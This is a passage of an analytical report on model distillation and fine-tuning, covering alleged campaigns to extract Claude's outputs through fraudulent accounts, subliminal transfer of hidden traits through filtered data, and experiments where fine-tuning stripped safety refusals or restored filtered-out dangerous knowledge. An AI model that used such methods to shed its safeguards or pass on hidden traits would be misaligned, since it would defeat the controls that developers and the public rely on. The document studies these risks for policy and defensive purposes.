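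Even so, this is the most relevant laboratory result for a regulator who hopes that refusals will contain a dangerous skill. Each answer can be harmless while the collection improves a model at something harmful, and a filter that examines one answer at a time will not detect this. The result does not establish whether the ability came from the stronger model. Kaunismaa and colleagues describe their work both as eliciting capabilities in the weaker model and as transferring scientific ability from the stronger one, and both may have happened.

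### Do the safeguards come along?

A student model can learn its teacher's caution if the training data contains examples of it. Gudibande and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT conversations and found that those given more conversations produced less toxic text, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about lost safety training applies better to a rival that leaves refusals out of its data.

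Some safeguards cannot pass to a student because they were never part of the teacher's weights. DeepSeek runs R1 behind a separate risk control system that checks for unsafe content. On 1,120 questions about sensitive subjects, R1 gave unsafe responses 25.2% of the time without this system and 8.5% of the time with it. When the testers added wording meant to get round the model's safety training, the figures were 85.9% and 4.3%. Neither a student trained on R1's answers nor a downloaded copy of R1 includes the control system. Whoever runs the student could install a similar one, but a person who wanted harmful answers would have no reason to.

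Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, describe the general problem as capability transferring more easily than the controls on it. Their paper contains no experiments, but DeepSeek's figures fit the description.

### Traits that nobody meant to pass on

Distillation can also give a student traits that its trainers did not want and cannot find in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to be obsessed with an animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed anything that was not a number and trained a student on the lists. The student became more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

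Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation that relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The teacher's preference for cats slightly alters which numbers it generates. Training a student with the same starting weights to reproduce those numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other tendencies. They did not find the effect between models that had started from different random weights, which suggested that the rival faced little risk unless its student was closely related to the flaw-finder.

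Later experiments have produced conflicting evidence about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on to the weights. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model seeing the same background instructions in training and testing. In one setting, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched and 12.9% when the researchers left them out of testing, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

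*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find the effect after training all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. It also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. When teacher and student came from the same model in the Pythia family, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every comparison student taught by an unbiased teacher, and the median increase among that 97% was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which has a different architecture, only 14% of students did, and their median increase was 2.5 points.

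The models were small, with at most about a billion parameters, and the traits were preferences for things such as animals, trees and colours. Neither paper tested whether models can pass on skills this way, and learning to find flaws in software is far more complicated than learning a preference for an animal. But the research shows that inspecting a training set for unwanted content is not enough to rule out unwanted traits. This is a bigger concern for a developer distilling one of its own models into a closely related one than for a rival copying an unrelated model.

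### Defences and who pays for them

Research on defences is older than the current dispute over unauthorised distillation, and less encouraging than a regulator would like.

Gudibande and colleagues reviewed two kinds of defence against distillation in 2023. One tries to detect afterwards that somebody trained a model on another model's outputs. The other makes copying slower or less effective, but also makes the teacher perform somewhat worse. They judged that the existing methods often reduce performance too much to be deployed, though they were summarising earlier work and did not measure the loss themselves.

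Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, are a detection method. They may help a provider prove where a student's training data came from, but only after the student has learned from it. Collection is hard to detect while it is happening because honest customers make similar requests. Many ask for step-by-step solutions or want a model to grade a large batch of answers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every distillation technique it lists also has innocent uses.

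Wei and Shu propose changing the teacher model. They want its ability to depend so closely on its internal stability that a student could not acquire the ability without also acquiring most of the stability. To their credit, they set out experiments that could prove them wrong, but they withhold the details an engineer would need to build such a model. They accept that the design might make models perform worse or cost more, but do not estimate by how much.

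Providers already hide reasoning, which also makes their models less useful to ordinary users. The security team that wants to know why the flaw-finder flagged line 212 gets a summary, or has to check the line itself. The Forum's brief contains no estimate of how much this affects users or how much distillation it prevents. A provider could also reveal only the few most likely words at each step instead of all the probabilities, but that would not reliably stop unwanted traits from spreading. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, students that learned from only the teacher's top 5 to 30 words picked up its preference for bears more strongly than students that learned from the full list.

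Limiting the number of requests is simpler, and it would probably hinder anyone trying to collect 800,000 long solutions. It would help much less against narrow copying. Gudibande and colleagues needed only 6,000 short examples to close most of the gap on one kind of question, and the small software company's scaffold may send the flaw-finder as many requests in a single job.

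## Unauthorised distillation of American models and what it achieved

OpenAI and Anthropic say that Chinese developers have used their models' answers, without permission, to train rival models. Their evidence mostly concerns how many answers the developers collected. It is much harder to establish how much those answers improved the Chinese models, and the American companies are poorly placed to judge because they can't see how other developers train their models.

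### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released R1. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes the more specific claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its owner, High-Flyer, did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment.

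*OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, treats the allegations as a sign that China relies on distillation to get round American chip controls. OpenAI's account of DeepSeek's conduct can't support a claim that broad, because a company can collect many answers from a model and gain little from them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accuses three Chinese companies of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

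| Company | Exchanges | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers for reinforcement learning; answering politically sensitive questions in ways that censors would accept |
| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; computer vision |
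| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; using and coordinating tools |

None of these skills is dangerous in the way designing a virus is, but a model that writes code and uses tools well is closer to being able to break into a network.

Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a company with "high confidence", using technical records and, in some cases, other firms' reports of the same activity. It did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the counts. Its account of the MiniMax campaign is the most detailed. Anthropic says it discovered this campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

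Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter dated 10 June. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic warned that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview sooner. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

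OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic was also pressing for tighter export controls. Anthropic argued in its February post that recent Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, and so doesn't show that chip controls have failed. The exchange counts cannot establish this. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits, where the accused companies could have contested its evidence. It also reported that commentators were notably unsympathetic to a company that had settled authors' claims over its own training data for $1.5 billion.

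Other American developers have made similar complaints. In written testimony for a House committee hearing in April, Yusuf Mahmood listed Google and xAI among them, though Musk has admitted that xAI itself distilled OpenAI's models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) quotes his explanation from the witness stand that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

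### How much training data this could provide

Anthropic did not say how long the 16 million exchanges were. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. This is far longer than an ordinary chat but plausible for an agent working through a programming job. At 10,000 tokens, the total is

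16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens

If the 16 million exchanges averaged between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens, the companies collected between 160 billion and 400 billion tokens. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1. At that rate the collection would have cost between $8 million and $20 million. The real figure may well be lower, because much of a coding exchange is text the customer sends, which costs only $10 per million tokens, and because Fable 5.1 is newer than the models these accounts were using. If the average exchange was only 1,000 tokens, the companies got 16 billion tokens for at most $800,000.

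Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it on about 20 billion tokens. Lambert's range is 8 to 20 times that, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's share would have been under 4 billion tokens, and he expects it to have had a negligible effect. This seems right for a large general model, but a small collection could still matter for a particular skill. Gudibande and colleagues needed 6,000 examples to close most of a gap on one narrow kind of question, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 25 times that.

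A company might distil even if it expected only a modest gain, because the estimated $20 million is small beside the hundreds of millions it can cost to develop a leading model. The exchanges may be worth more to a Chinese company than it pays for them, because it may have money but be unable to buy enough chips. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, since the provider's chips produce the training data.

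Some of the exchanges may not have become training data. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic later claimed some queries to Moonshot's Kimi models reached Claude, including one linked to the Chinese military about analysing surveillance footage. If the February total includes such queries, part of it came from Moonshot customers who received Claude's answers without knowing it. That would still be unauthorised use, but the answers would have served those customers rather than trained another model.

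Data that did reach a training run may not have helped. Lambert says researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. Working out how to combine those outputs with the student's other training is a research problem, and he suspects that Chinese developers have become good at it.

### Restricting access to Claude's reasoning

On 12 October Anthropic said it had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extract from Claude by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and tightened limits on access to the reasoning. As an example, Anthropic said the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had tried to distil Claude while building its model GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

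Ten times as much reasoning gets through at the 90% end of the range as at 99%. The figure also covers only reasoning, so a distiller can presumably still collect final answers. And Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so any it misses is absent from both the earlier total and the later one. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that the claims rest on Anthropic's internal evaluations, and that the company admits it does not know how long the defences will hold.

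These measures also provide some of the evidence that the older research on defences lacked about the burden on legitimate users. Anthropic says its filter blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company's newer models give developers less freedom to alter a conversation containing Claude's reasoning, although it accepts that such changes have legitimate uses. According to Clubic, several developers had to rewrite parts of their software.

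Anthropic also says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. That is several times the 160 to 400 billion tokens estimated for the February campaigns, so either distillation had grown considerably or the earlier count had missed a lot of it. Turning away this traffic also suggests that Anthropic was willing to lose substantial revenue, which is mild evidence that it believes its own warnings.

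### Chinese documents and a late model

The firmest evidence that Chinese developers train on the answers of American models comes from their own papers. On 17 November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 bilingual examples for training a large Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for dividing a programming job among several agents to train a smaller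 model. The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to requests for comment.

The researchers described this work themselves, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on an American company's word. Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use in China. But the documented examples are small, and GPT-4o was an old model by the time of the latest paper, in February 2026. The examples also provide little evidence about the alleged campaigns with fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to build competing models, but there are exceptions, and a published experiment may or may not break the terms.

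A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

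Better evidence might come from what happens when developers can no longer get answers from American models. On 26 November Reuters reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites two unnamed people who described the delay, one of whom attributed it "partly" to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

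If the source is right, Z.ai had relied on answers from American models enough that losing them slowed its work. The safeguards probably made some difference, since the company had built its plans around getting past them. But this is one anonymous person's account of one model, and GLM-5.5's size could alone explain the delay, as it is about four times as large as the model Z.ai had been building on. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week. The source expected new American limits on rented computing power to delay GLM-5.5 further, perhaps into 2027, which would make it even harder to tell how much of any later delay was due to the safeguards.

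Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* had predicted that ending distillation would set some Chinese developers back temporarily, and would hurt independent ones more than big technology companies with plenty of their own data. Z.ai's trouble fits that prediction, but nobody knows yet whether the setback will be temporary.

### The case that distillation is overrated

Sokhansanj, a legal scholar, argues that nobody has shown how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI progress. His main example is DeepSeek, which had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax but makes some of China's most powerful models. If Chinese progress came mainly from copying Claude, the company that copied it most would probably have the best models.

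This is a good objection to treating exchange counts as a measure of benefit, but weaker evidence that distillation does little. The counts cover only Claude, and OpenAI says that DeepSeek was also collecting outputs from OpenAI's models. A developer with weaker engineers may also need to copy more. Comparing companies would then make distillation look useless even if it had helped all of them, just as people who take more medicine tend to be sicker even when the medicine works.

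In a later piece, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert gives technical reasons for doubt. He says distillation helps most when a model is starting on an unfamiliar kind of problem and the teacher's worked answers can get it going. The developer must still generate and filter more data, then do a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns mostly from its own attempts. As that last stage has grown, distillation's share of the final performance has shrunk. He also says the best teacher is often a smaller, less famous model, because the strongest models' answers can be hard to train on.

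This part of Lambert's argument has experimental support, since *Distillation Scaling Laws* and the work on capacity gaps described the same difficulty with strong teachers. His claim about the shrinking share rests more on expert judgement. He also builds open models that depend on this sort of data, so restrictions could make his work harder. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that distillation helps but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

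Some people who favour strong action accept much of this. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, want the US government to sanction the companies responsible, but they call the amount of capability transferred "unclear and disputed" and say that Chinese developers make genuine advances too. They worry partly that officials may mistake borrowed ability for independent ability and so overestimate how well China would do without American models. Just Security similarly argues that Chinese efficiency did not come from engineering alone. That is compatible with Lambert's view, and the disagreement is over how much distillation contributed.

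### What the accused companies' models can do

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability within a week. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The test evidently gives credit for partial success. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes. The best closed models did this on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

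The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the testers did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

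As of July, anyone with enough computing power would soon be able to download a model that could occasionally break into a weakly defended network from start to finish. That capability matters for public safety however Moonshot achieved it.

GLM-5.3, released in August, appears to be stronger. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had independently verified. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored well below Mythos 5, at 54.4% against 78.0%. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests, in which GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as the older Mythos Preview's 56.

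The lag implied by these results varies with the test and the models compared. Anthropic had reported on Mythos Preview's abilities by April, so an open-weight model caught up on that one test in about four months, well under the one-year upper limit that Bengio and colleagues had estimated for open-weight models generally. Z.ai's figures imply no lag behind the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but a substantial one at exploiting them. Kimi K3's results in July also showed a large gap. Lambert adds that Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the Americans than they are, which is a reason to give more weight to tests run by outsiders.

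### Why the scores don't show where the ability came from

One would expect a short lag whether Chinese companies were copying American models or were good at developing their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, which covers how developers with little computing power keep pace, discusses replicating other companies' innovations. A developer can replicate a training method without copying any model's answers, and a benchmark score would not show which it had done.

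Timing can sometimes rule out a particular teacher model. Lambert says that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came too late to have influenced Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. But this doesn't rule out earlier Claude models. Other teachers may also have contributed indirectly, through open-weight models trained on American models' answers.

GLM-5.3 shows how hard the question is to answer even when unusually much is known. Z.ai says it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that the new cyber skill came from further training, including reinforcement learning on longer and more varied tasks. Anthropic says Z.ai extracted cyber abilities from leading American models. These accounts could both be true. On one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.2 took full control of a program in none of 100 tasks and GLM-5.3 did so in 4. Since the base model was the same, the improvement presumably came from later training on American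 models' answers, reinforcement learning or both.

If distillation and reinforcement learning each made the other more effective, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Suppose the flaw-finder's rival has a model that finds 20 flaws. Distillation alone would raise this to 25, reinforcement learning alone to 30, and both to 45. Distillation would therefore help the original model find 5 more flaws, but help a model that has already had the reinforcement learning find 15 more. A regulator asking what would happen if distillation stopped should use 15, while someone asking what a model can learn from the answers alone should use 5.

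Sokhansanj wants CAISI to investigate whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities, and whether existing open-weight models would provide the same help. The most direct method would be to train one of two identical copies of a base model on the American models' answers, then give both copies the hacking tests. Z.ai could do this with its own training data, but it has little reason to publish the result. CAISI could try it with an open-weight model and new answers from Claude. That would show what distillation can add under those conditions, but not what it added to GLM-5.3.

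## Fine-tuning: what further training adds to a model

Z.ai said GLM-5.3 got its new hacking skill through further training of a base model the company already had. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try the same thing on a smaller scale, with or without training on a stronger model's answers. Experiments have begun to show when such training adds knowledge and when it only brings out abilities the model already had.

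### How further training works

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples with answers. The security firm might have 5,000 code samples, each with a description of its flaw. The training program shows the model a sample and adjusts the weights to raise the probability, q, that the model gives to each word of the correct description. The loss for each word is −ln q, as in distillation from text. If the model gives "overflow" a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61, and at 60% it is 0.51.

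Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the cheaper method that came up in the research on subliminal learning, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. The weights in one layer form a table of numbers, W. LoRA replaces this with

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Multiplying them gives a table the same size as W. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the engineers choose a rank of 16, so that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. The number of trainable numbers is then

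Full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

LoRA: (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072

LoRA trains less than 0.8% as many numbers as full fine-tuning of the weight matrix W, but it can make only fairly simple corrections to W. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections but requires training more numbers.

Engineers can save the trained A and B tables as a separate file, called an adapter. If a model with 7 billion weights has 128 tables of this size and the engineers correct all of them, the adapter holds about 17 million numbers. At two bytes per number, that is 34 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model. The adapter contains only corrections to a particular model's weights, so an adapter for a closed model is useless to anyone who doesn't have that model's weights. Adding the corrections to a different model would probably make that model worse. But if the base model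 is open-weight, the recipient can download it for free, so sending them the adapter has almost the same effect as sending the whole fine-tuned model.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks relies on a program that can tell success from failure, so it doesn't need example answers. Hacking exercises suit it well. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, by breaking a code or getting into a practice system, and the program only has to check whether the text is right. If the model succeeds in two of eight attempts, training makes the steps in those two more likely. If all eight fail, training has no success to reinforce, so this method works best on tasks the model can already do occasionally.

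### Who can see the training

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model by uploading examples. The provider trains and runs the customised version, and can read the examples, refuse to use them and test the model before the customer gets access. A person who fine-tunes downloaded weights does it on their own computers, where nobody else sees the data or the result.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models is misguided, because fine-tuning is also a risk when providers offer it. It cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. The experiment is a fair warning about hosted fine-tuning, although the model is several generations old and the result doesn't show what providers' checks would catch today. It is a weaker argument against restricting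 open weights, since a provider that discovers the problem can delete the customised model.

Inspecting the examples can also miss harmful training data. Kaunismaa and colleagues showed in a chemistry experiment that training data can make a model better at something harmful even when each item looks harmless.

Removing an open-weight model's safeguards takes little fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, using negligible computing power, undid safeguards that developers had added after the main training. When OpenAI tried this on its own open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on ordinary tests held up.

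### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

That result comes from the most thorough of these studies, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI carried out before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. It examined how dangerous somebody else could make the model. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could do a lot of further training but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers then played the attacker, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

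Wallace and colleagues trained the model to use a web browser while working on biology problems. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, but the researchers attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%. We can't tell from those two scores how much the model learned from the training. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data specifically for that skill.

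To make the model better at cyber attacks, the researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, then tested it on harder ones from professional competitions. It improved so little that the difference could have been due to chance. They also tested it on five simulated networks, where every model, including OpenAI's closed model o3, scored zero without hints. Fine-tuning on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, which is a form of distillation, did not help either.

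The result was poor partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures also had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent, and a few hundred hacking exercises did not fix these problems.

The study concluded that the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged even the fine-tuned versions to fall short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

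OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to release the model. But its comparison with other open-weight models, if anything, overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss. The researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss and tested the Chinese models as published, and the Chinese models would probably have looked even more competitive if they had been fine-tuned too. However, the researchers used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, so others might be able to make gpt-oss more capable than they did.

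The tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 show that the cyber result is now a poor guide to what open-weight models can do. Z.ai presumably used far more than 264 exercises to train GLM-5.3. The gpt-oss study is good evidence that a modest amount of specialised training did little for a model that its developer had already trained heavily, but we can't infer from it what a larger effort would do for a stronger model.

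*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls analysis of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning "currently uncommon in practice".

### Learning from 33 successes

A far smaller budget can still improve a weaker model. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a Princeton-led study, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end Nvidia H100 chip, costing under $36. Their agent, built on a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters, initially solved 58% of test challenges from a high-school hacking competition on an average single attempt. Within the budget, they raised that rate by more than 40%, which would put it above 81%.

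The headline figure reflects the largest gain, which came from having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, not from fine-tuning. The researchers counted a challenge as solved if any of up to 15 attempts succeeded, so some of the improvement over a single attempt comes simply from having more tries.

The study's fine-tuning results are better evidence of where an ability comes from. The researchers ran the agent once on 54 practice challenges, kept the 33 successful attempts and trained the model on them. It then did better on 36 challenges it had not seen. But when training continued for ten passes through the data, its attempts became more alike, so giving it many tries helped less than before.

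The model learned only from its own successful attempts, not from an expert or a stronger model. The program that checked the flags did add some information, because it identified which attempts to learn from. Even so, this is about as close to pure elicitation as fine-tuning gets, and it worked with very little data.

### Facts that the developer left out

Elicitation can't bring out facts that a model never learned. Some developers rely on this by removing dangerous material from the text they use in pretraining, the long first stage of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning restores the missing knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some, they first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which took out 8% to 9% of the total. The models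 trained on the filtered text did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the withheld subject and about as well on everything else.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about that subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards.

The researchers' most useful experiment for telling learning from elicitation was to fine-tune models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. One of the later safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of a dangerous subject. Models with this safeguard rapidly regained their ability to answer the biology questions after the fine-tuning. The articles can't have taught them the answers, so they must already have had the knowledge. The filtered models did not improve, which suggests that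 they lacked it.

Even so, the filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, such as a search tool might provide. None of the defences that the researchers tried, alone or together, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

Later research supports the finding that filtering lasts longer than safeguards added afterwards. *DETER* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which finer-grained filtering became more effective as models got larger. But those added safeguards are very cheap to remove, so filtering that lasts ten times longer is still not much protection. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume that the person already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model, but some would-be attackers have neither the text nor the skill.

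Filtering also has to be thorough. When training gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not halved.

### Models of genes and proteins

Biologists use models that work like language models but learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of sentences. Developers usually publish the weights, and some have left data on dangerous viruses out of the training data as a precaution. Evo 2, which models DNA, was trained without data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants.

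Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on some of the viruses left out of its original training data. The improvement depended on how closely the fine-tuning data resembled the test data. When they held back one species and trained on its close relatives, the model took less than an hour on one H100 GPU to predict that species' sequences as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. When they held back a whole genus, the next larger group, a much longer run improved predictions by only about 20% in one virus family and hardly at all in another.

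Predicting a sequence is different from predicting its function, so the researchers also tested how well Evo 2 ranked mutations by their effects on viral proteins. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1 with laboratory measurements. Evo 2 scored 0.034 before fine-tuning and 0.164 after about 29 hours of training on an H100 GPU, close to the score of a model whose developers had not filtered viruses out of its training data. But the researchers got 0.159 without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple statistical formula to Evo 2's internal activity. They concluded that the model already contained much of the relevant knowledge.

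This conclusion is probably too strong. The researchers fitted the formula using 5,600 mutations with known effects, which also supplied information. When they did the same with an ordinary language model that had no training on DNA, it scored about two-thirds as well as Evo 2. Evo 2's advantage over that model is better evidence of what Evo 2 had learned before the fitting, and this advantage is much smaller than its raw score. All these correlations are also low, and the researchers say their findings don't show that Evo 2 is a real-world threat.

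The study lacked an identical Evo 2 trained with the viruses included. In October 2026 Maiwald and colleagues, a team that included Britain's AISI, made that comparison for proteins. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size.

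Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins then restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, the recovery that needed the most compute took between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or $47 to $79 of computing. This is far below the compute thresholds that some laws use for modified models. The compute needed rose with model size. The model with 650 million parameters needed between 4.1 × 10¹⁸ and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a model 4.6 times as large needed roughly three to six times as much. Maiwald and colleagues think the compute needed could become an obstacle for much larger models, but they trained only one model of each kind and did not test this.

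Fine-tuning recovered part of the loss without any viral data. The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of other proteins, which the filter had never excluded. This closed 63% of the original gap in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. So the filtered model partly lacked a general skill that it could learn from permitted data, while the rest of what it lacked depended on having seen viruses.

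### Who supplied the ability

Jain and colleagues (quoted by O'Brien and colleagues) argued in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top. The later experiments support this better for skills than for facts. The Qwen model improved at hacking by training on its own successful attempts, and gpt-oss improved in biology largely because it stopped refusing and used a browser. But training on unrelated text didn't restore the biology knowledge missing from the filtered language models, and the filtered protein models needed viral data to recover fully.

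When fine-tuning only uncovers an ability, the base model's developer has already supplied that ability by publishing the weights. The person who fine-tuned the model made the ability usable, which may matter a great deal in practice. A developer can fine-tune its own model before release, as OpenAI did, to estimate what others will uncover.

When the training data contains facts that the model lacked, the data's supplier contributed part of the ability, and the base model contributed the general competence to use them. If the data consists of a stronger model's answers, the supplier is that model's provider, even if it did not agree to this use. The supplier may have had no dealings with whoever trained the model. Most of the relevant protein data is in public databases, whose curators can't know what each visitor will do with it. Restricting the most dangerous data might still work better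 than restricting fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models learned little about one family of viruses from data on others, so withholding a family's data would make it much harder to train a model on that family.

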